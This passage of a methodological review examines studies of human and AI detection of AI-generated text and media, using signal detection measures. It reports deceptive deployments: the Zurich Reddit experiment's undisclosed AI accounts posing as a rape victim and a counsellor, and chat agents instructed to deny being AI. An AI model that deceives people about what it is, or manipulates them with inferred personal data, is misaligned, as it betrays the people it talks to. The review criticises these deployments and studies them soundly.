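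If the judge had instead become more skilled, the two rates could move in opposite directions, which moving a cut-off alone can't cause. For example, if the judge flagged 69% of AI texts and only 7% of human ones, d' would be about 2 and c would still be about 0.5.

Often both rates rise and d' rises too, so researchers need to calculate d' and c instead of comparing percentage points. In the warning example, the gap grows from 34 to 38 points, which looks like a small improvement in ability. Accuracy is also misleading. The warning raises it from 67% to 69% if half the texts are AI, but lowers it from 82% to 69% if 5% are AI.

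### Deepfake videos with and without a warning

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed about 1,080 people in the UK five clips each of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. Two other groups saw four of those clips and a high-quality deepfake, which was always shown fourth. The researchers warned one of these groups beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake.

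When asked, 32.9% of the unwarned viewers who had seen the deepfake said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips. Viewers below the median age were more suspicious but no better at detecting the deepfake. About 44% of them reported something odd when every clip was genuine and 42% when one was fake, compared with about 23% of older viewers.

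Warned viewers selected every clip they thought was fake. Lewis and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included the deepfake and no other clip, and 21.6% of viewers met this standard. The 45% who selected more than one clip were therefore always marked wrong. If the other 55% had each picked one clip at random, only about 11% of all viewers would have been right. The result looks like guessing only when compared with the 20% expected if everyone had picked one clip at random.

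The result is about twice that chance level. Among viewers who selected a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, but it was always the fourth clip, so a preference for that position could have contributed. The rule is also strict, since someone who judged each clip separately with 65% accuracy would get all five right only 12% of the time.

The experiment can't show whether the warning changed d' or c, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. Lewis and colleagues plausibly suggest that the warning may have made viewers suspicious of genuine clips too, but the wording "at least one" also encouraged them to select several. Asking both groups afterwards which clips were deepfakes would have allowed a direct comparison.

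### Warnings that reduce belief in genuine videos

A general warning can make people doubt a genuine video even if it doesn't mention that video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 people a video in which an actor posed as a politician and called for doctors to try essential oils before conventional cancer treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

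Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised agreement by 0.50 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, which was not a significant difference. Participants couldn't tell the two versions apart with or without the warning. The warning therefore shifted their criterion towards "fake", with no sign that it raised their sensitivity.

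In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. Among viewers who were warned, 35% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24% of those who were not. The warning also made viewers 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. The experiment had no fake version for comparison, so it measures only false alarms, but it shows that they can affect what people believe about a real politician.

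Other kinds of information might work better. Ternovski and colleagues tested only an alarmist message, and they caution that teaching people what to look for could have a different effect.

### Training with example images

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short training methods in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. Their analysis covers 1,112 Americans, who each judged ten AI images and five real photographs, one at a time. The table gives each group's average results, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

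| Training | AI images caught | Real images flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| A spot-the-error game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Ten practice images with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| An explanation of image generators | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

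Tips with example images raised the hit rate by 13 points, the largest gain. They raised d' by about 0.2 and lowered c by about 0.3. If c had stayed at 0.35, the hit rate would have risen by only about 4 points, so most of the gain came from judges being more willing to say "fake". All five example images were AI-generated, which may have made them more willing.

Geissler and colleagues write in their abstract that the training improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images". But accuracy on real images fell by 4 points in this group, and the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 9. They had set 5 points as the largest difference they would ignore, and their test was inconclusive, so the result isn't evidence that trust in real images was unaffected. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups caught significantly more AI images than the untrained group.

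*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes a longer lesson for 32 US government analysts. They judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session and then judged 40 more. The session included 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, an imbalance that could easily have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often. To reduce this risk, the trainers used real images with ordinary faults, such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

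The researchers compared hits with false alarms. Training improved the judges' sensitivity, with d' 0.36 higher afterwards (p = 0.003). Their criterion, c, was 0.12 lower, a shift towards answering "AI" that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

The paper's main claim is harder to accept. It attributes the improvement to a 14.2-point gain on real images, with only a small gain on AI images. Half the analysts saw image set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. Comparing the paper's regression estimates for the same set before and after training can show the effect of training.

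| Images | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI, set B | 77% | 84% |

Accuracy rose by about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images, which is the opposite of the paper's account but consistent with its signal detection results. The 14.2 points come from subtracting one group's change from the other's. Both groups received the training, so this subtraction removes its effect and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the two image sets. The gain in overall accuracy is then about 5 or 6 points instead of the reported 9.

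Even that smaller gain may include some benefit from practice, since there was no group that judged 80 images without training.

### Feedback on pairs of texts

In the study by Geissler and colleagues, ten practice images with feedback had no effect. But Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found a clear benefit when feedback continued throughout the test. They asked 255 Czech speakers to pick the human passage in each of 17 pairs of short passages. One passage in each pair came from a human text, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same text. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right, and the others saw only their overall results at the end.

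Participants were right on 55.5% of pairs without feedback and 65.1% with it (d' of about 0.20 and 0.55). This difference reflects greater sensitivity, because a paired test has no criterion for saying "AI" that could have changed. Accuracy improved from pair to pair only with feedback, so practice alone probably did little. The 65.1% is an average over the whole test, including early answers from people who had learned almost nothing yet.

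Much of the benefit of feedback may have come from correcting an assumption that participants tended to make, that the more readable passage was human. They actually found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Participants without feedback relied on this assumption more heavily, and several of them were consistently wrong.

The procedure may also have encouraged the mistake. For every pair, participants had to say which passage was easier to read and then immediately say which was human. Putting the readability question at the end for half the participants would show whether it affected their answers.

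It isn't clear why feedback worked here and not in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues. Milička and colleagues gave more feedback and used different materials. They also used pairs, so the feedback on each trial revealed the sources of two comparable passages. In either kind of test, feedback trains the judges while the researcher is measuring them. Researchers studying what people can do without training should leave feedback until the end, and those studying learning should report results by trial.

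### "Is this AI?" and "Is this human?"

In a single-item test, "Is this AI?" and "Is this human?" require the same decision, so an ideal judge would do equally well with either. But some people tend to answer "yes" when unsure. A judge with a d' of 1 whose criterion shifts by 0.25 towards "yes" would label 77% of AI items and 40% of human items as AI when asked "Is this AI?". The same judge would label only 60% and 23% as AI when asked "Is this human?". Naming both sources in the question, such as "Did a person or an AI system make this?", removes the "yes" answer. Reversing the order of the options for half the judges balances any preference for the first.

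Wording may also change d' by directing attention to different features. With pairs, Zhao and colleagues found that people were better at picking the AI answer than the human one. Evidence on single items is scarce, but *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested a related question, the wording of labels attached to literary passages. Both people and language models favored passages labelled as human work. Replacing "AI-generated" and "Human-written" with the matching terms "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" left the bias about the same size. Small changes of wording may therefore matter less than expected, but judging the quality of a labelled passage is a different task from guessing its source.

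Changing the category in the question is riskier. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) asked viewers whether an educational video had been "digitally altered". In one experiment, 54% said yes to a video with a deepfake face and voice. In another, 63% said yes to an ordinary recording with a ghosting filter, and they were right, although no AI was involved. "Altered", "fake", "out of the ordinary" and "AI-generated" cover different things, so a study should ask about the same category it draws conclusions about.

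A judge can be biased even when the question is worded neutrally. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, the model llama-4-maverick correctly labelled 98.5% of the real photographs but only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o.

### Unsure answers and confidence scales

Some studies let judges answer "I don't know", so their results can depend on how researchers count that answer. In the deepfake experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, 14% of people who saw the real video said it was altered, 47% said it wasn't and 39% didn't know. Of those who saw the video with a deepfake face and voice, 54% said it was altered, 18% said it wasn't and 28% didn't know.

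| "I don't know" counted as | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| "Yes" | 82% | 53% | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| Missing | 75% | 23% | 1.41 | 0.03 |

The same answers therefore give a d' anywhere from 0.84 to 1.41. Leaving out unsure viewers gives the highest value because it keeps only those who answered "yes" or "no". Treating "I don't know" as a middle step between "no" and "yes" instead gives two points on the curve of hits against false alarms. The area under a curve fitted through them is about 0.76, equivalent to a d' of about 1. This method uses every answer, but assumes that unsure viewers had intermediate evidence and weren't just inattentive.

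It is usually better to make judges choose a side and let them express doubt through a confidence scale. Geissler and colleagues offered four options: "definitely fake", "probably fake", "probably real" and "definitely real". They omitted a midpoint so that every answer would favor real or fake, and included the "probably" options so that people could call an image fake without being certain. Four options also give three points on the ROC curve, although the study's main analysis combined them into "fake" and "real".

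A confidence scale records how strong the evidence seems to the judge, who may be wrong. In the Czech study, people without feedback were right on fewer than half the pairs for which they chose the highest confidence level. Researchers should therefore use confidence to draw the curve, but shouldn't treat confident answers as more accurate. An "I don't know" option is still useful in a study of decisions where people can abstain in practice, as when a moderator can pass a video to a colleague. Researchers should decide how to count those answers before collecting data.

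### Examples and the order of the test

Examples shown before a test train the judges, even if they are only meant to explain the task. Mai and colleagues found almost no benefit from playing listeners examples of fake speech, but Groh and colleagues found that showing viewers an obvious deepfake at the start made them more suspicious of real speeches. If judges need examples, it is safer to show equal numbers of AI and human items and to avoid unusually easy items of either kind. A comparison group without examples would show whether the examples changed d' or c.

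Earlier test items can act as examples too, so each judge should see the items in a different random order. Comparing answers to the first few items with answers to later ones shows whether judges became more suspicious or more skilled during the test. The order of questions can also influence answers, so Ternovski and colleagues left the direct question about deepfakes until the end.

### Wording that makes assumptions reportable

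For a single-item test of ability, the instructions could be:

> A person wrote some of these texts without using AI. An AI system wrote the others, and nobody edited them. For each text, a computer chose one kind or the other with equal chances. You will see your results at the end. Who wrote this text?

The options would be "definitely a person", "probably a person", "probably an AI system" and "definitely an AI system", with the order reversed for half the judges. These instructions define both categories, so judges don't have to decide whether a text that a person wrote with AI help counts as AI. They also give the share of AI texts and when feedback will come. A study of ordinary suspicion would leave out the sentence about equal chances.

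The published study should reproduce the exact instructions, question and answer options, along with any warning, examples or training. It should also state what the people who produced the human material knew about the test. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared 1,999 pairs of documents. In each pair, one writer had seen a warning about AI detection and the other hadn't. Judges picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54% of the time, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the judgments were independent. A warning to writers can therefore change a test's results even if the judges never see it.

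## Measuring detection when nobody has been asked to look

Judges who are asked about AI, however neutrally, learn that some of the items may be AI-generated. Most people who mark an essay, answer a forum comment or scroll past a video have had no such hint and are busy with something else. In an unprompted study, the number of people who report AI depends on whether they consider that an item might be AI-generated, whether they can tell it from human work, and whether they mention it.

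### Three steps to a detection

An unprompted reader has to wonder whether a text is AI, decide that it is, and say so where the researchers can record it. The detection rate is therefore a product:

detection rate = P(considers the question) × P(decides "AI", having considered it) × P(says so, having decided)

When asked, a judge with a d' of 1 and a neutral cut-off calls 69% of AI texts and 31% of human texts AI. Suppose that, when not asked, the same judge wonders whether a text is AI for one text in five, and mentions half of the suspicions that result.

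| Step | AI texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the question | 20% | 20% |
| Decides "AI", having considered it | 69% | 31% |
| Privately detected or suspected | 14% | 6% |
| Suspicion recorded, if half are voiced | 7% | 3% |

A newspaper could report that 93% of AI texts went unnoticed, although this judge would get 76% of pairs right. Even a much better judge, with a d' of 3, would catch only 19% of AI texts unasked, compared with 93% when asked, and no amount of skill could raise the unasked rate above 20%.

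The unprompted rates can't go straight into the formula for d', because it would treat everyone who never thought about the question as having answered "human". Doing so would give 0.45 for the 14% and 6%, and 0.38 for the 7% and 3%. The ratio of the two rates, however, stays at about 2.2 to 1 at every stage, provided people wonder and speak up equally often about both kinds of text. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is also the factor by which a spontaneous suspicion should raise the odds that a text is AI-generated.

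That proviso can fail, since a strange phrase in an AI text may prompt the reader to wonder who wrote it. Readers are then already distinguishing AI texts from human ones to some extent when they start to wonder, and researchers can detect this only by counting how often readers suspect human texts too.

### AI answers in university exams

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to online psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They used 33 invented student accounts to enter 63 scripts in five modules, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students. Markers flagged four of the 63, so 94% went undetected. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 15%.

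Any concern about poor academic practice or misconduct counted as a detection. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI, and if only those two count as detections, 97% went undetected.

The markers didn't know about the study, but ChatGPT was in the news daily, and some of them had put exam questions into it to compare its answers with suspicious ones. Their general guidance on misconduct also told them to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that didn't support the claims, all of which are common in AI text. They may therefore have considered whether a text was AI-written more often than most readers do. But their main task was grading, and a flag could lead to a misconduct case against a student, so they had good reason to keep a weak suspicion private. A low flag rate can also be sensible when AI scripts are rare. If 5% of scripts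 were AI-written, the most accurate judge with a d' of 1 would flag fewer than 1% of those AI scripts.

Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,134 real scripts the markers flagged, so readers can't calculate d'. Given that the markers missed 94% of the AI scripts, d' would be about 1.4 if they flagged two real scripts, 0.8 if they flagged 11, and zero if they flagged 72.

Even with that number, the comparison would be imperfect, because Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some real students had used AI too. A correct flag on one of those students' scripts would be counted as a false alarm. Exam answers written before ChatGPT existed or under supervision would make better controls.

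The study is good evidence that this exam system caught few unedited AI scripts, which is what a university most needs to know. It is weaker evidence that such scripts are "virtually undetectable", as the paper describes them. Only 16% of student scripts scored higher than the median AI script in the same module, so the grades partly separated the two groups. Markers evidently responded to a difference, but they gave the AI scripts higher grades instead of suspecting AI use.

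### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), measures persuasion. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. The AI comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the model setup, compared with 3% for human comments.

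The researchers discuss detection only near the end of the draft, where they write that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They treat this as confirmation that AI content is hard to distinguish from human content. But they don't describe searching systematically for such concerns, counting how often users suspected human commenters of being AI, or asking users afterwards. A user who said nothing may never have wondered, may have wondered and decided the writer was human, or may have recognised the AI.

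Users who suspected that a commenter was an AI had a reason not to say so publicly. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (2025), a post archived by the AI Incident Database, they explained that Rule 3 didn't prevent people from discussing the fake accounts under that post. This suggests that calling another commenter an AI would normally risk breaking the rule. Suspicious users could also report a comment privately or stop replying.

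The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and wrote that Reddit had already removed others for violating its terms of service. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, counts 34 accounts in total, so Reddit had apparently removed about 20. The removals may have come from routine spam checks, so they don't show that anyone recognised the comments as AI, but they cast doubt on the claim that nobody noticed.

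The comments were also not typical AI output, because for each post the system wrote 16 candidates, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content.

The missing comparison with human commenters matters because people sometimes suspect other humans of being AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, lists a thread by a dating-app user whose match took them for an AI bot and cut off contact. If r/ChangeMyView users had often accused human commenters but never the AI ones, the AI would have seemed more human than people did. But we could infer very little about the AI comments if users had accused nobody.

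### Objections to the experiment, and the replies

The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a language model first inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The moderators objected that users had not consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

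*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory on online communities, argued that it had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

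The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which included the chatbot study and three others (Ho, 2025). The university's ethics commission thought the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, but it formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

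The Reddit researchers are right that labelling each comment would have defeated the purpose. But they could have asked the moderators for permission, which the moderators say they would have refused, or recruited people willing to join a study without knowing its exact aim. The Reading markers hadn't consented either, but their university had authorised the study, paid for extra marking and invited them to sessions explaining it afterwards. The Reddit experiment also deceived people without collecting the data needed to interpret their silence as evidence about detection.

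### AI teammates and a question afterwards

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 905 paid volunteers for ten-minute text chats in groups of three. The researchers analysed the judgments of 786, after excluding incomplete sessions, failed group matches and unusable records. The groups ranked survival equipment, debated a self-driving car dilemma or invented a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents instructed to write casually, make occasional mistakes and deny being AI. The volunteers had consented to take part in research, but the researchers told them only that they would work with other participants, not that any teammate might be AI.

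After the chat, participants rated each teammate on humanness and other qualities, then answered "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". They learned about the AI agents only at the end of the study.

| Teammate | "AI" | "Human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate was 31.7% and the false-alarm rate 27.6%, which gives a d' of 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). These rates treat "Not sure" as an answer other than "AI", but d' is similar if those answers are left out (0.12) or counted as "AI" (0.09). Even the upper limit of the interval, 0.26, would predict only 57% correct in a paired test. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because it treats the judgments as independent although each person judged two teammates.

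This is much stronger evidence than silence on a forum. Participants judged human and AI teammates under the same procedure, so the study supports the conclusion that they could barely tell these agents from people, if at all.

Participants also leaned clearly towards "human". They called 29% of their teammates AI when 44% were, and the criterion, c, is 0.54, or 0.37 without the "Not sure" answers. Yan and colleagues call the tendency "slight" because a different measure of bias, β, was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But β is the height of the AI curve divided by the height of the human curve at the cut-off, so when the two curves almost coincide, it is close to 1 wherever the cut-off lies.

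In groups with two people and one AI, a statistical model could tell AI from human teammates using features of the conversation such as vocabulary and tone. It reached an AUC of 0.98, and did as well without timing data. Participants tended instead to cite quick replies or scripted-sounding messages, which were poor guides. They still rated AI teammates slightly lower for humanness, at an average of 5.10 out of 7 compared with 5.40 for human teammates, a gap of roughly 0.18 standard deviations that is unlikely to be chance.

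The final question put everyone through the first and third steps by making them consider whether each teammate was AI and give an answer. The d' therefore measures how well people could judge from memory after a chat in which their attention was on the task. It doesn't show how many had wondered during the chat whether a teammate was AI. An open question before the ratings, such as "Did anything about your teammates strike you as unusual?", would have given some indication. A second group that knew about the AI beforehand would have shown how much deliberate attention helps.

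### A realistic feed, but with a question

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) showed 1,276 people images, audio and video one at a time in a realistic interface resembling a news feed, and required them to classify each item as authentic or synthetic. Because participants were looking for AI throughout, the study doesn't measure how often people notice it unprompted.

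Average accuracy was 51.2%. People correctly classified 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.09 and a criterion of 0.33. They were least accurate on images (49.4%) and most accurate on video with sound (54.5%).

In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Cooke and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using conditions that people don't meet in daily life: paired tests, instant feedback, unlimited time and telling participants what percentage of the items is synthetic. They suggest that these conditions explain why most earlier studies of audio and video found higher accuracy than they did. They cite an experiment by Josephs and colleagues in which divided attention and short exposure made detection worse.

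The argument is persuasive. Hardly anyone receives a fake video beside the genuine one, so a score of 86% on matched pairs would falsely reassure someone planning for election disinformation. The harm depends on whether people actually detect a fake, and they can miss it through inattention as easily as through poor perception.

The argument for paired tests is that a realistic setting changes attention, criterion and perception together, so a low detection rate doesn't show which of them is responsible. This matters because each problem has a different remedy. If people don't think of the question, a prompt might help, although general warnings can also make them doubt genuine material. If they suspect AI but stay quiet, they need an easier way to report it. If they can't perceive any difference, neither remedy will work, and they need labels or software. In a paired test, people don't have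 to think of the question, decide whether to report a suspicion or set a criterion for saying "AI", so the result depends mostly on perception. Jones and Bergen use a two-partner game that nobody plays in ordinary life, but they value the Turing test partly because it can reveal which cues people use to tell humans from machines.

Cooke and colleagues draw conclusions about both perception and setting, so they need both kinds of evidence. They write that people's "perceptual detection capabilities" are no longer a viable defence, but they also argue that the news feed setting lowers performance. Their experiment didn't vary the setting, and its items differed from those in earlier studies, so it can't show how much of the low accuracy the setting caused. Their feed also left out captions, comments and the chance to check a source, as they acknowledge. Randomly assigning people to see the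 same items either in a feed or in pairs would test their explanation directly.

### What makes a field study interpretable

Most of the weaknesses of the exam and Reddit studies have practical fixes. The first is to include human items that arrive in the same way as the AI items and whose sources the researchers can verify. On a forum, researchers could randomly assign each post to receive a comment from either an AI or a recruited human writer, using equally new accounts so that a difference in account history isn't mistaken for a difference in writing.

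Researchers also have to record suspicions about AI and human items in the same way. They should decide beforehand what counts as a suspicion, such as a public accusation, a private report or a question about whether the writer is a bot, and have the messages coded by people who don't know which items came from AI. Suspicions about human items may be rare, so the study needs many human items. If the true rate were 3%, 63 human scripts would produce about two suspicions, while the 1,134 in the Reading study would have given an estimate with a standard error of half a percentage point.

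The third requirement is a direct question once the exposure is over. Suppose that people voice suspicion of 7% of AI items and 3% of human items, and that when asked later, the same people call 69% of the AI items and 31% of the human items AI. The later answers give a d' of 1. Dividing 7 by 69 suggests that people voiced only about 10% of potential detections, and this rate is the product of the rates for the first and third steps. For the human items, 3 divided by 31 also gives about 10%. A substantial difference between the two results would probably have meant that people were readier to wonder, or to speak up, about one kind of item.

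This calculation assumes that people use the same cut-off when asked as they would have used unasked, and that they remember the items well enough. Being asked may make them more suspicious, so this question should come last, after an open question about anything unusual and another about whether they had wondered about AI at the time. The second of these helps separate people who never considered AI from those who did but didn't say so, although some will believe in hindsight that they had suspected it. Researchers could estimate how much of any failure was due to memory by showing the items again to a random half of the participants.

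## Choosing who or what does the judging

In a field study, the judges are whoever comes across the AI output, but in an experiment, researchers can choose them. That choice can matter more than whether the judges see single items or pairs. In one experiment with magazine and newspaper articles, readers who never wrote with language models did little better than guessing, while readers who often wrote with them were right more than nine times out of ten. A claim that AI output is "indistinguishable" is therefore incomplete without a description of the judges.

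### Information in the output and information a judge uses

The total variation distance, D, is the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any possible judge could reach when sorting a given kind of material. D is 0 if AI and human items come from the same distribution. Apart from sampling error, D is at least as large as the gap that any real judge reaches.

In a study of image captions, people flagged 46% of AI captions and 33% of human ones as AI-written, so D is at least 0.13. A simple classifier flagged 83% and 28%, which raises the minimum to 0.55 and shows that people used little of the information the captions held about their source.

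Since judges can overlook or misread information, no experiment with judges can put an upper limit on D. But if several capable and very different judges all fail to tell AI output from human output, a large D becomes less plausible.

### People and GPT models judging the same answers

Zhao and colleagues set out to measure the information in the answers separately from each judge's use of it. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair of answers to a question about one of eight stories. The researchers kept only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story, so judges couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each comparing its own answers with people's.

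| Judge | AI answers from | d', asked for the AI | Pairs right | d', asked for the human | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 77% | 1.10 | 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | 65% | −1.11 | 28% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 65% | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 91% | 2.01 | 90% |

The d' values are the published ones, and the percentages are estimates calculated from them, accurate to one or two percentage points. The percentages are easier to compare with other studies because the published d' values were calculated differently, in two ways, from the usual method for pairs.

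Zhao and colleagues subtract one z-value from the other without dividing by √2, which makes d' 41% larger than the usual formula would. They also calculate d' for each pair of answers and then average the results, although only four people judged each pair in each order. When all four were right, the hit rate was 100% and z had no finite value. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and 0 out of 4 into 10%. Even perfect judges would therefore score only 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

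For GPT-5 as judge, the two departures from the usual formula nearly cancel, since that formula gives a d' of about 1.9 for 91% of pairs right. The missing division matters more for people judging GPT-5's answers. Including it lowers their d' from 0.77 to a little under 0.6, but doesn't change the ranking of the judges.

Participants were less accurate against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, partly because they still gave length substantial weight. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human answers, but GPT-5's were not. Participants who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typing errors when asked to find the AI answer, and they found it more often. The GPT-5 comparison also used new human answers, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

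### The twelve-feature classifier

To find out how much information the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of each one, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition, detail and vocabulary. They took the difference between the two answers on each feature. A logistic regression multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, s, into a probability that the human answer came first:

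probability = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the classifier means finding the weights that best predict the known sources, with a penalty on large weights. For GPT-5, dense punctuation was a sign of the AI, and typing errors were a sign of the person. The classifier was right on 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs.

The 12-input formula's 92.5% is an accuracy on pairs, so the fair comparison is with people's 65% and 55% and GPT-5's roughly 90%. GPT-5 judged about as well as the formula. Zhao and colleagues chose the formula's inputs from the judges' explanations, so people made poor use of the kinds of clue that judges mention.

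The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled pairs, while the people received no training. With 12 features and only 120 pairs, its score would also be inflated if the researchers had tested it on the pairs it learned from. The methods section describes cross-validation for choosing the penalty size, but doesn't state whether the 92.5% comes from pairs left out of the fitting. Some inflation is possible, but hardly enough to explain a lead of more than 25 points over people.

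### GPT-4's reversed scores

A judge with a consistent idea of AI writing should pick one answer when asked which is the AI's and the other when asked which is the human's. GPT-4 picked the GPT-4 answer about 65% of the time when asked which was the AI's and about 72% when asked which was the human's, so the question hardly affected its choice. The simplest explanation is that it preferred the longer answer in both cases.

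If the researchers had asked GPT-4 only to pick the AI answer, they would have concluded that it had moderate sensitivity. GPT-5 did equally well whether it was asked for the AI answer or the human one. GPT-4 also favored whichever answer came first, choosing it more than three-quarters of the time when asked for the AI answer. Anyone using a language model as a judge should therefore ask it to pick the AI answer and, separately, the human answer, and show the answers in both orders.

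A model's explanations are a less reliable check than its choices. GPT-5 described detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but a regression on its choices showed that it treated all three as signs of a human.

### Readers who often write with language models

Because each person in the study by Zhao and colleagues judged only one pair, the results can't show how ability varies between people. The average would be 65% whether everyone had a 65% chance of being right or 30% of people were always right and the rest guessed.

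*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found something closer to the second possibility with nine freelancers. The freelancers judged articles one at a time, in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers received no training or feedback.

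All nine judged the first batch, where GPT-4o had written the AI articles. The four who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, for a d' of 0.13. The five who often wrote with language models caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones, for a d' above 3. Their average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.4 out of 5 versus 4.0, so asking people how sure they are would have been a poor way to find the experts.

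The less experienced readers took unusual words, a neutral tone and run-on sentences as signs of AI. The experts knew which words language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and knew that run-on sentences are more typical of people.

Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among their first five, then recruited four more with a similar background, and all four did well, so the high scores weren't just the luckiest from a large group. But results from nine people can't establish that writing with language models creates the skill, since people who already pay close attention to prose may be more likely to take work that involves it.

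Other evidence on experience is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but no better at identifying GPT-4's. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship between chatbot use and accuracy in their two-partner Turing test. A model's habitual phrases are more likely to appear in a 700-word article than in a few short chat messages, and the machine in a chat may be prompted to avoid them.

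### Pooling several judges

The five experts then judged all 300 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Each expert judged between 79% and 96% of the articles correctly. Their majority vote misjudged only one article, which was written by o1-pro.

Majority voting among the five expert readers helped most where one of them did badly. That reader caught 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound more human, while the majority vote caught 97% and 100% respectively. If the readers' mistakes were independent, their individual error rates would predict about one wrong majority verdict in 300, which matches the result.

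Independence matters because judges who share the same mistaken belief can't correct one another. Suppose n judges each have a sensitivity of d', and their ratings of items from the same source correlate at r. The sensitivity of their average rating is then

pooled d' = d' × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)r))

Five independent judges, each with a d' of 0.5, would have a combined d' of 1.12. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the combined d' would be 0.75, and adding more judges could not raise it above 0.91.

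Voting also does little for judges whose accuracy is close to chance. Five independent readers who are each right 52.5% of the time would be right about 55% of the time by majority vote. If judges tend to mistake AI items for human ones, voting lowers their accuracy. Five people who each get 42% of pairs right, like the untrained participants who judged AI faces, would get about 35% right by majority vote.

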